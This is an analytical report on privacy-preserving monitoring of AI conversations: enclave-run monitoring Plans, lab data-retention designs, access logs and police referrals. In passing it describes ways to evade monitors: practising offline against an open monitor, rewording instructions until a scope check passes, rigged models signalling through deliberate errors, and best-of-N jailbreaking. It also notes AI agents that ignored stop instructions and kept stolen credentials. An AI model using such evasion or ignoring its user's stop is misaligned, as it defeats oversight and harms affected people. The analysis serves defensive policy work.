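Suppose the policy covers nerve agents and an OpenBrain employee submits an instruction to find supporters of a political party. The scope check should reject the instruction. If it doesn't, the filters in steps 3 and 4 may still catch the result.

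The third step uses ordinary code because both sides can work out exactly what it will do, whereas a cleverly written input might cause a language model to make an exception. A fixed program recognises only patterns, though, so it can find a phone number but would probably miss an identifying description such as "the mayor's sister, who runs the bakery".

The minimum group size also limits what the Plan can be used for. It suits questions about trends, such as how many users ask about a certain kind of fraud. A lab trying to find a single customer making a nerve agent would need a Plan without that minimum, and would have to protect everyone else some other way, for example by releasing only a yes or a no.

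The researchers have published the prototype's code and a demonstration that runs sample Plans from start to finish in a real enclave, but the demonstration is not ready for regular use. They expect that writing a Plan will resemble negotiating a contract, with each side proposing changes to the wording, and that people will need better tools for checking how a prompt behaves on data they have not seen.

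Because the lab could still run another monitor elsewhere, the researchers suggest combining the Plan with an auditor who works temporarily inside the lab. The auditor decides which questions are worth asking, turns one into a Plan that releases perhaps one yes-or-no answer a week, and returns periodically to confirm that the Plan is still connected to the live system and to look for new questions. This would give some evidence of completeness, but it depends on what the lab lets the auditor see.

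### Appealing against a flag

The model will sometimes flag innocent conversations. Under the proposal, the flagged party has a fixed period to send the enclave more context, or a follow-up question that the other side should accept as equivalent. A chemistry teacher whose question about nerve agents triggered a flag could submit the lesson plan. The model judges the appeal under instructions that both sides have already signed, so neither side can use the appeal to extract data or widen the scope.

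Someone might abuse this by submitting one version after another until the model accepted one. A public ledger therefore records every rejected query, every appeal and its outcome. When an appeal succeeds, the model adds a summary of a few words, such as "corrected a misspelled name". An honest customer's ledger should show only an occasional correction, so a long run of failures would suggest abuse.

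The summary is a weak point because it is public and the model that writes it has just read private evidence. A fixed list of categories would be safer.

The researchers argue that a good appeals process lets them make the classifier more sensitive, so it misses less. That seems optimistic for mass monitoring. If ten conversations in a million are dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, about 10,000 innocent people would have to clear themselves for every ten real cases. They could appeal only if they knew about the flag. A lab can tell a business customer that its account was flagged, but a police force would rarely tell a suspect.

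### What one bit can reveal

The enclave can limit each run of a Plan to a single yes or no, so the answer can reveal at most one bit of information, even if the model misbehaves completely. But the answers from many runs can together reveal more.

If everyone in the world were on a numbered list, an auditor could ask whether the author of a conversation is in the first half, then ask the same question about whichever half remains, and so on. Each answer halves the number of candidates, so *n* answers can distinguish between 2ⁿ people. Thirty-three answers are enough for the whole world, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion.

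| Group | Yes-or-no answers needed | Time at one answer a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 employees of one company | 10 | 10 weeks |
| 1 million users | 20 | 20 weeks |
| 8 billion people | 33 | About seven and a half months |

A real snoop would ask about traits, such as whether the author lives in Europe or works in a hospital. The search would take longer, because those questions rarely split a group evenly and the model would sometimes guess wrong. But the method would be the same, and each answer would comply with a one-bit limit.

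A blocked result can also leak information. If the lab can receive "yes", "no" or nothing, each run has three possible outcomes, and 21 runs would be enough to distinguish between more than ten billion people. The enclave can avoid this by returning "no" whenever it blocks a result.

For some questions, even a one-bit answer can reveal too much, such as whether an employee has been talking to a journalist. Asking whether each of a million users supports a certain party would produce a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is less than a typical photograph. The lab would then have a complete list of the party's supporters, apart from the model's mistakes.

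The Plan therefore has to limit the questions as well as the size of the answers. If the only permitted question is whether a conversation seeks help with a nerve agent, asking it 33 times about the same conversation reveals little more than asking once. If a Plan lets the monitor write new questions, as OpenBrain can, it should also cap how many the monitor may ask about any one person, much as a privacy budget does.

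### Practising against an open model

Both sides can download the open model and test its judgements before they sign. A customer could also practise evading it, as with any monitor whose code is public, and Shumailov and colleagues warn that this can happen offline, where nobody is watching. A lab could likewise reword an instruction for finding political opponents until its own copy of the scope check returned "valid", and the public ledger would show only the version that worked.

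The lab's side of this is fairly easy to guard against. Monitoring instructions are few and contain no personal data, so someone from the customer or a regulator could read each one instead of relying on the model. Customers' messages are too numerous and too private for that. A second model could look for attempts at manipulation, and the contract could penalise anyone caught, but a determined customer could practise against the second model too.

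Keeping the model secret would make it harder to practice against, but one side would then have to trust a model it could not inspect. A rigged model could send messages through deliberate mistakes, for example by raising a false alarm whenever a customer was working on a rival product. One remedy is to have five models from companies in five countries vote on each case, so that at least three would have to be rigged the same way to change the result. This would take about five times as much computing.

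Models also make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. The two sides can measure the error rate on invented conversations before signing, though the LinkedIn researchers' experience with mock data suggests the real rate could be quite different. People could read a sample of real cases to measure it, but this would bring back some of the intrusion the enclave was meant to remove.

### Whose agreement counts

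The two parties who sign a Plan may not have equal bargaining power. A bank may be able to negotiate the wording with an AI lab, but an ordinary user would probably only be able to accept it. If an employer signs for its staff, the people whose messages the model reads have not agreed to anything. Someone under criminal investigation cannot be asked to agree to a Plan.

Trask and colleagues raise this problem themselves. Their framework enforces whatever information flow its designers consider ideal, and they point out that one must always ask "ideal for whom?"

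It would help if a third party also signed the Plan, such as a trade union on behalf of employees, or a judge where the subject must not know about the surveillance. Even a Plan the customer could not negotiate would have one advantage over a privacy policy, because the lab could not widen the scope without the customer finding out. But the lab could still refuse to serve anyone who rejected the new version.

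### Making surveillance easier to accept

Some critics reject the whole approach because a promise of privacy could make mass surveillance acceptable to people who would otherwise oppose it. Trask and colleagues' argument for structured transparency gives this worry some support. They observe that society passes up valuable uses of data because the risk of misuse is too great, and they want better tools to make those uses possible. Such tools would clearly benefit medical research, but the surveillance searches that governments now pass up may be the ones people most want them never to make.

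To monitor everyone's conversations today, someone has to hold readable copies, which is unpopular and expensive to do securely. A scan that releases one bit per person sounds much less threatening. It would also fit the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's reasoning that automated sorting does not affect privacy until someone sees a result. Once every conversation passed through the enclave, extending the search from nerve agents to protest would take only a new Plan and the signatures to approve it.

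Supporters can reply that AI labs already screen conversations. Customers have no technical means of checking what the labs look for, and a signed Plan would take power away from the labs.

Both arguments can be right, depending on what the system replaces. Moving the search into an enclave with a narrow Plan reduces surveillance if a lab's staff can already search everything. The same technology would add surveillance where nobody searches now, as with the photos that Apple decided not to scan, even if each answer revealed very little. The protection lasts only as long as the second party is free to refuse. If a law required labs and customers to sign whatever Plan the government wrote, their signatures would no longer show that they had freely agreed to it.

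## How AI labs monitor business customers and what those customers can verify

AI labs already scan their business customers' conversations for misuse, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both changed how they do it. The labs had promised some customers **zero data retention**, meaning they would not keep prompts and responses after processing them. Both labs came to think the checks they could run under this promise missed too much. They now offer designs that let the customer store the records while the lab's software reads them.

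### Misuse that shows only in a pattern

Businesses usually reach OpenAI's models through its API, and by default OpenAI keeps logs of that traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of OpenAI's classifiers, according to its documentation on data controls. A hospital or a bank can apply to have its content left out of these logs. If OpenAI approves, its classifiers still check each exchange as it happens, but OpenAI does not keep the text.

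Checking exchanges one at a time misses some kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a request, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describing a less obvious case in which a user asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

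Thieves also use stolen logins, and often the only sign is a change in the account's usual behaviour. An AI agent may also keep working after its user has told it to stop, and a classifier that never saw the instruction has no basis for flagging it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against about 50 organisations in which one AI agent handed attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

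A lab could keep only the classifier's score for each request and discard the text. That would expose someone who sent hundreds of blocked requests, but it would miss Houze's user, whose questions each look harmless. Keeping the text is therefore most useful for catching careful attackers who spread their work out. Neither lab's announcement of its new system gives a figure for how much misuse the older checks missed, so customers cannot easily judge whether the extra records are worth the risk.

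### From the June rule to the November beta

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for its strongest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Customers with zero data retention had to turn retention on to use them. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule applies on every platform that offers these models, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and now also covers versions 5.1 and 5.2. Customers kept their existing terms for older models.

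Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 as a result, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, also refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it did not want to expose its private questions. In a risk report that August, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

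OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it announced Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across conversations while keeping zero data retention. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the 30 days of records in their own cloud accounts. Until that was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with no retention.

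This concession is in tension with the June rule, which Anthropic had called essential for stopping sophisticated attacks. Anthropic limited the concession to customers' own internal applications, kept its real-time classifiers running and reserved the right to withdraw the concession. A known bank is presumably a safer customer than a new account with no history. But Anthropic had cited stolen business logins as one reason for retention, and a bank's logins are among the most valuable to steal.

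OpenAI began rolling out its system in phases on 22 September. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on 24 November that Anthropic's system had entered public beta. Both systems are for business customers, and the labs handle consumer chats under separate rules.

### Where the records go

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the beginning and end of its process. The middle steps below come from *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, in which the consultancy Convective summarises OpenAI's implementation guide.

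1. The model answers a request, and a classifier checks the exchange.
2. If the classifier refers the exchange for a closer look, or a sampling rule selects it, OpenAI's software encrypts the prompt and response.
3. The software writes the record to the customer's own Amazon or Microsoft storage. The customer must not delete it for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a note of where the record is.
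4. Automated systems examine related records together.
5. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, while the customer receives the full alert.
6. The customer investigates. It can send OpenAI the conversation to support an appeal, but it does not have to.

The second step affects what the system can catch. Suppose the sampling rule kept one exchange in 100. If someone sent 300 versions of a forbidden request, the system would store about three, and there would be an 80 per cent chance that it stored at least the two needed for a comparison. If someone asked five careful questions, the chance of storing two would be only about one in a thousand. To catch a patient attacker, the system therefore depends on the first classifier flagging questions that look almost harmless.

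Anthropic's design appears to keep more. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen logins. When they find something, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can collect from its own storage. Pogorelec reports that Safety Cases contain no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversations itself.

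| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI, customer's storage | OpenAI, OpenAI's storage | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of records | Anthropic, or the cloud company that sells access | Customer's cloud account | OpenAI | Customer's cloud account |
| Encryption keys | Anthropic's or the cloud company's; eligible customers can use their own | OpenAI's, with the customer's as an option | Customer's, under the design announced in August | Customer's, as an option |
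| What lab staff can see | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers | Category and severity of alerts | Category and severity of alerts | No conversations, if the customer chooses fully automated review |
| Who reviews flags | Anthropic | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The protections in the last column apply only if customers choose them. Storage in their own cloud account, their own encryption keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer that chose only storage might still have Anthropic employees reviewing flags.

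When a customer buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company rather than Anthropic operates the safeguards, and the data stays in the cloud company's environment. This puts an independent company between Anthropic and the records, but the customer has to trust Amazon or Google to run the monitoring as described.

### Customers who review their own flags

Anthropic says many customers, especially in regulated industries, wanted their own people to review flags. Strict rules govern who may read lawyers' files and unpublished financial information, and a bank's security team already has the necessary clearance. The team also knows the context and can ask the engineer whose request looked like an attack whether she was testing the bank's defences.

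The arrangement is weaker when the customer is the one misusing the model, because a company using it to attack rivals would receive the alerts about its own attacks. OpenAI would still learn the category and severity, and could act against the account. In its announcement, Anthropic described flags going directly to the customer but did not say whether it receives a copy. Its Usage Policy and real-time classifiers still apply to such a customer, but Anthropic considers them inadequate for detecting patterns of misuse.

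Both labs let the customer choose who reviews alerts, so even in an honest company, the person who reads an alert may be the one who caused it. Flock's audit tool has a similar weakness in towns where the police chief receives the warnings.

This monitoring also has a downside for the customer's employees. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes customers keeping the prompts and responses and investigating alerts internally. An employer that previously left no such record with its AI provider may now hold 30 days of what its staff typed. The employees are monitored, but the customer's right to check the lab does not give them a right to check their employer.

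### "Our staff cannot see it"

OpenAI promises that its personnel will not have access to customers' content under Private Safety Processing, but this does not rule out its systems reading the content. The DeepLearning.AI article points out that software has to unlock a conversation to scan it, wherever the conversation is stored.

Customer-held keys do not remove this access. In OpenAI's general system for customer-managed keys, the key stays in the customer's cloud account, but the customer gives OpenAI permission to encrypt and decrypt with it, so OpenAI's software can ask the customer's cloud to unlock a record. The customer can withdraw that permission. Convective reports that when customer-managed keys are turned on, OpenAI's own key is not enough to decrypt a stored record.

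This helps protect against a curious employee, a thief who copies the stored files, or a lab that wants to browse old conversations after the customer has left. It does much less against a change in what the software looks for. If OpenAI or Anthropic set its monitor to look for customers building rival AI products, the monitor would still have permission to read the records, and the staff-access promise would still be true because no employee would need to see a conversation.

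A government could use the same gap. Even if the lab had no stored conversations to hand over, an official could order it to add a category to the monitor.

### When people can still look

Both labs make exceptions to these promises. American law requires AI providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI scans every image a customer uploads. If its classifier detects possible abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, even for customers with zero data retention.

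Legal demands are a second exception. When OpenAI stores the records itself, it excludes them from human review "unless required by applicable law". Records that OpenAI never had are safer from such demands. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said this did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had no logs to preserve for them. The new designs weaken this protection because the logs now exist in the customer's cloud account, and a court could presumably order the customer to produce them.

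Under a control called Safety Retention, OpenAI can also make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Its staff may then read exchanges that its classifiers flag. OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing before making the change, which is fair to honest customers but can also alert those misusing the model.

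Anthropic's 30-day rule has the widest exception, because the company's approved reviewers can read any conversation that its automated systems flag. Anthropic can also keep flagged content for more than 30 days. The DeepLearning.AI article puts the limit at two years under Anthropic's general policy.

### A log of who looked

Anthropic records each of these human reviews in a log that it calls "tamper-proof", meaning that the reviewers cannot suppress or change the entries. This does not protect the log from Anthropic itself. Eligible customers can ask for Access Transparency, which sends them a record of each view. Of the measures described here, it comes closest to letting customers audit the monitoring.

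An entry, as Anthropic documents it, contains the following:

| Field | What the customer learns |
|---|---|
| Time of access, time of recording | When someone opened the message and when Anthropic logged it |
| Message ID | Which message they opened |
| Organisation, workspace and sometimes user profile | Whose message it was |
| Department | Which Anthropic team looked, such as Safeguards |
| Reason code | One of four permitted reasons |
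| Position in the signed log | Where to find the matching tamper-evident entry |
| Employee's email address | Nothing, because Anthropic always leaves it blank |

The entry includes the message ID that the API returned with the response, so a customer that stores these IDs can identify which exchange an Anthropic employee read. The customer can then read the exchange and consider whether the stated reason makes sense.

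Two of the four reason codes apply when an employee views content. `safety_review` means the employee was investigating a possible breach of the rules, and `incident_response` means they were investigating an incident affecting the customer. The other two apply when Anthropic keeps content longer than usual. `policy_violation_investigation` marks content preserved during an investigation, and `csae_report` marks evidence for a report of child sexual exploitation.

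Preservation matters most to customers who hold their own keys, because Anthropic re-encrypts the preserved content outside the customer's key. The customer can then no longer block Anthropic's access to that content by withdrawing permission. The customer still receives an entry, whether a person or an automated system started the preservation.

Entries can take up to two business days to arrive, so a customer might not learn until Tuesday that someone read a message on Friday. Customers can still use the entries for an audit, but they arrive too late for the customer to stop the access.

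The signed log is still in beta. It is append-only, and the customer can check inclusion and consistency proofs on its own computers. But each customer has a separate log, so it doesn't have many outsiders watching it, and a deletion could go unnoticed unless the customer saves the signed roots.

The log leaves out a great deal:

- **Automated processing.** Classifiers and abuse-detection systems can read every message without creating an entry, except when they preserve content.
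- **Reviewers' identities.** The customer cannot tell whether one employee opened 50 messages or 50 employees opened one each.
- **Most of Anthropic's products.** Consumer plans, Claude Enterprise seats, Cowork and Claude in Chrome are outside the log, as are files and batch jobs sent through the API.
- **Several cloud platforms.** The log does not cover Claude on Amazon Bedrock, Google's managed service or Microsoft Foundry.

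Entries in Google Cloud's log of staff access can include the case number of a customer's support request and the employee's location, according to *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*. A customer can check the case number against its own support tickets but has nothing to check `safety_review` against. That label is closer to the one-word reasons in Flock's logs, although the customer can at least read the message concerned.

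### The five claims from the customer's side

**Authorisation.** Access Transparency shows which department's staff viewed data and why, but not who approved it. Customers that hold their own encryption keys have more control over automated monitoring, because the software can read stored records only while the customer permits it. They cannot withdraw permission from the live system in the same way, since the model has to read a prompt to answer it.

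A customer can check where its records are and who may open them, but it cannot check what the classifier looks for. In early September, the DeepLearning.AI article noted that neither lab had disclosed its criteria for judging something unsafe. Large customers have had some influence. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial industry group helped define what automated review could see and when a person could look. This consultation falls short of a signed monitoring Plan, under which the lab would need the customer's agreement to look for something new.

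Customers can gather some evidence of what a lab monitors by sending invented conversations through their own accounts, some about organising a trade union and some about building a rival AI model, and seeing whether an alert appears. An alert would prove that the monitor was looking for more than the lab had announced, but the lack of one would prove much less, because the lab could record the result without telling the customer.

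Anthropic states that an empty Access Transparency feed means no human there has viewed the customer's content. That is true only if every internal tool that can reach the content creates an entry. The FBI's "advanced filter function" escaped a similar logging rule. Customers cannot test for such a gap because they cannot make an Anthropic employee open a message with each tool.

Storing the records in the customer's own account gives better evidence. The cloud provider, not the lab, can log each time the monitoring software fetches a record, and the customer controls that log, which would show an unexpected burst of reads. But the log covers only the stored copy. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic says neither it nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer, and the customer has to trust that claim.

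Neither lab's announcement mentions a secure enclave or an attestation that would let a customer confirm which classifier ran. Anthropic has a white paper on enclaves, but *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on private AI services, describes it as a high-level overview without a deployable implementation. OpenAI's Tetali called the use of enclaves for safety checks "an open area of exploration" and listed appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved difficulties. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing, and prospective customers should first check whether it says OpenAI offers an attestation.

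Software updates are an obstacle because a lab may want to change its classifier within hours of discovering a new attack, and each change would alter the measurement that customers expect. The lab could log a commitment to each version, much as Tinfoil logs its releases.

The signal OpenAI receives from each alert is meant to contain only a category and a severity level. If there were ten categories and four severity levels, it would carry a little over five bits. The customer receives the full alert and can check that it matches the conversation. But the customer cannot see everything that leaves the computer running the monitor, so it cannot confirm that OpenAI receives nothing else. Customers of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can open a Safety Case and confirm that it contains no prompts, but they also cannot confirm that nothing else is sent.

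Outside experts may be able to examine what customers cannot. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot that places assessors from the research organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, their remit includes safeguards and monitoring systems. An assessor who could read the classifier's instructions and trace where its results go would have better evidence about scope and output than any customer has. Customers would learn only what the assessors could publish, and the pilot covers only OpenAI.

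## Consumer chats, police referrals and government customers

People who use ChatGPT or Claude on a personal account can check far less of the monitoring than business customers can. They do not hold the records or the encryption keys, and Anthropic's Access Transparency log does not cover consumer plans. The consequences may also be more serious for them, because a flag on a personal account can lead to a police visit.

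### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence in ChatGPT conversations:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. The tools include classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists.
2. Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context, including the user's pattern of behaviour over time.
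3. The staff dismiss the flag, ban the account or escalate the case.
4. Escalated cases get a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
5. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to appeal a referral to the police. Any such appeal would come after the police had the conversation.

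On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced "over 200 law enforcement referrals" from July to September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown by place or outcome, no figure for an earlier quarter and no way to check the number. OpenAI said the referrals were disrupting violent plots and linked to two news reports to support this.

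One of those reports concerns a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) relays the BBC's account of the case. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

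If the lawyer is right, the disclosure may have been too narrow to judge fairly, since a violent sentence reads differently in a story the chatbot was helping to write. If OpenAI published a cryptographic commitment to the whole conversation with each referral, a court could check that it had received the full text.

### Three decisions about threats

The case that did most to shape OpenAI's police referrals began in June 2025, when its automated system flagged the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed and banned the account, but OpenAI did not tell the police. About a dozen employees had read the conversations and some wanted to call the Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. The company's leaders decided against it.

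In a letter to the Canadian government after the shooting, OpenAI's O'Leary (2026) wrote that the reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning". She said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention a target, a weapon or a date, and would refer the same account today. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI also discovered that the shooter had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

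The classifier had flagged the right account, so a valid zero-knowledge proof that it ran correctly would not have changed the outcome. The outcome depended on a staff decision about whether to refer the user to police, made under criteria that OpenAI has described only in outline. OpenAI could log a commitment to each version of its referral criteria, and an investigator could then read the version that applied in June 2025 and judge whether staff had followed it. Outsiders currently have to rely on OpenAI's own description of the decision.

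Anthropic made the opposite decision in Florida. On 26 September 2026 a woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report described in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company reported them. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. The sheriff said she told investigators that she used AI like a "diary".

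Florida's law covers a written threat only if the writer makes it in a way that lets another person view it, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry*. That leaves the court to decide whether the woman's entry qualifies. She may have thought she was writing to a machine, but the monitoring that led to the report is also the best evidence that other people could read what she wrote.

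Six weeks earlier, a Claude user in San Francisco said he owned an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) takes the details from the San Francisco Standard. Anthropic banned the account and called the police. The man said he had been joking, and as of 4 September he had not been arrested or charged.

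He wrote the message on a Friday afternoon and Anthropic called on the following Tuesday morning. That was slow if the company thought an attack was imminent. If it didn't, then it doesn't require an imminent threat before it calls. The threat was against Anthropic's own staff, which is a good reason both to take it seriously and to have somebody independent review the decision later. Brinsa accepts that Anthropic should have acted in both cases, but complains that he can find no public description of who decides, how fast or against what threshold.

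### Ten dangerous conversations in a million

Even a very good classifier will mostly flag harmless people if what it looks for is rare. Suppose that a million conversations include 10 dangerous ones, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. A reviewer then reads every flagged conversation, and correctly judges 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and 95 per cent of the harmless ones.

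| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 9.9 | 1,000 |
| Reported after one review | 9.4 | 50 |
| Reported after a second, independent review | 8.9 | 2.5 |

About one flag in 100 is real, so without review the police would receive conversations from roughly 1,000 harmless people for every 10 dangerous ones. One careful reader cuts the 1,000 to 50, but about five in six of the people reported are still harmless. For nine in ten reports to be right after a single review, the reader could wrongly pass on only about one in 1,000 harmless conversations.

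A second review does much better, and OpenAI's escalation stage is presumably meant to work this way. But the table's figures depend on the second reader judging independently. A reader who sees that a colleague marked a conversation as dangerous may be inclined to agree, so the second review would remove fewer false alarms. It can also remove true cases, as happened with Tumbler Ridge.

The assumed danger rate of 10 in a million may be too high. O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users, so 200 referrals in a quarter is about one user in a million or fewer. If one conversation in a million is dangerous, the same classifier produces about 1,000 false flags for each real one.

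Reading flagged conversations is itself an intrusion. In the example, staff read about 100 harmless conversations for every dangerous one, and the harmless ones are likely to include fiction, dark jokes and people describing violence done to them. Moving the records into a customer's cloud account or an enclave would not reduce that number, which depends on the classifier's error rate and on who reads what it flags. At five minutes each, 1,000 flags take about 83 hours to read. A company that scans 100 million conversations would have about 100,000 flags, which would take about 8,300 hours, and tired or hurried reviewers make more mistakes.

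### What the companies have published

Police can get a conversation in two ways. They can ask for it, or the company can volunteer it, and the rules differ.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When it volunteers a conversation | "Imminent and credible risk" of harm to others | Good-faith belief that disclosure is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or property |
| When it answers a government request | Valid legal process, or an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury | Valid legal process, or an emergency that may result in imminent physical harm or death |
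| Published number of threat referrals | Over 200 in the third quarter of 2026 | None in its transparency figures |
| Published error rate for referrals | None in its April or October posts | None in its transparency figures |

Anthropic's wording for volunteered conversations is broader than OpenAI's because it includes harm to property and does not mention imminence. An earlier version of the policy, effective in July, also allowed disclosure to address fraud or other illegal activity and to enforce Anthropic's own terms, according to *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a critical post on LessWrong. Anthropic still requires valid legal process for police requests outside emergencies, so the post's title goes too far for those requests when it suggests that good faith now "replaces a warrant". But a company does not need a warrant to volunteer a conversation.

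A privacy policy describes what a company may do, and the working threshold could be much stricter. Users have no way to find out.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives more figures than OpenAI gave for its referrals, but they are not about referrals. From January to June 2026 Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About one appeal in nine or ten succeeded, but only 3.5 per cent of banned users appealed. If the 42,000 overturned bans were the only mistakes, 0.4 per cent of bans were wrong. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans were wrong. The true number is probably well below that, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but the figures don't show where it falls between the two estimates.

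The same page lists 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child abuse reports. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known images and 2,018 from a classifier designed to find new ones. Separating the two is useful because the methods make different kinds of mistake. A third category has 193 reports, which brings the total to 14,825 and leaves 254 reports outside any listed category. An auditor would ask why, though there may be a simple explanation.

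Threat referrals such as the Florida one seem to fit none of the published categories. Anthropic divides its figures on government requests into demands for content, demands for account details, emergency requests and requests to preserve data, all of which the government initiates.

### Studying conversations in bulk

Some systems let a company learn about its users' conversations without staff reading them. Anthropic described the best-known one, Clio, in December 2024. A Claude model notes the topic of each conversation and is told to leave out personal details. Software groups conversations with similar topics and drops any group with too few users. A model then writes a short description of each group, and finally a model removes any descriptions that could still identify someone. Staff see the groups and their sizes.

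In a test on invented conversations in many languages, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. Anthropic has since used it mainly to study how people use Claude. This research includes the Economic Index, a series of reports, begun in February 2025, on the work tasks people use Claude for.

Anthropic also uses Clio for safety. Clio helped Anthropic find classifier mistakes, such as flags on people calculating damage in the game Dungeons & Dragons. It also revealed a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic removed the accounts, so staff must have been able to trace the group back to individual users. Whether Clio protects privacy therefore depends on who is allowed to trace users, which outsiders cannot check. They also have to trust Anthropic that the filters ran at all.

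Google's "provably private insights", which it described in October 2025, puts a similar process in enclaves so that outsiders can check more of it. Google applied it to Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on its Pixel phones:

1. The phone encrypts the data and attaches a policy listing the programs that may process it.
2. Enclaves holding the keys release them only to a program on that list whose attestation is valid.
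3. An open language model inside an enclave answers a fixed question about each transcript, such as what topic it covers.
4. Another program counts the answers and adds differential privacy noise.

Only the noisy counts leave the enclaves. The code is open and a public log records the programs, so outsiders can look for programs that release more than they should. The noise also protects users whatever the language model does. If the model copied a phone number into its answer instead of naming a topic, the program would release only counts to which no single user could contribute much. Clio lacks this guarantee because its final safeguard is another model.

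Neither system can show whether the police should have received a particular conversation. Clio drops small groups, so it would leave out a single referral. Differential privacy is stricter, since a noisy total of referrals would look much the same whether or not it included the Florida woman's. To judge her case, a court or an auditor with permission would have to read her messages.

Private counting could supply the missing error rates. A company could have independent reviewers judge a sample of flagged conversations, then release only a noisy count of the ones the reviewers thought harmless.

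### When the customer is a government

When a government agency is the customer, the agency does the monitoring instead of the company that supplied the model, and the company may want to check how the agency uses it.

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department began when the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance, that such surveillance was already illegal, and that a supplier should not decide how the military uses what it buys. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, answered that the law has gaps, since the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant and use AI to combine them.

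In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could also keep defence contractors from using Claude. Anthropic sued. In interim rulings, a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures in March, and an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a designation made under a separate law. The litigation concerns whether the government may punish a supplier for insisting on limits, so a win would not by itself give Anthropic a way to check whether a customer had kept to them.

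OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department as Anthropic's collapsed. The published terms ban "unconstrained" monitoring and "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. They also cover personal data that the government buys commercially, which partly addresses Amodei's point. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use the service. OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and involve staff with security clearances. It presented these measures as stronger protection than contract wording alone.

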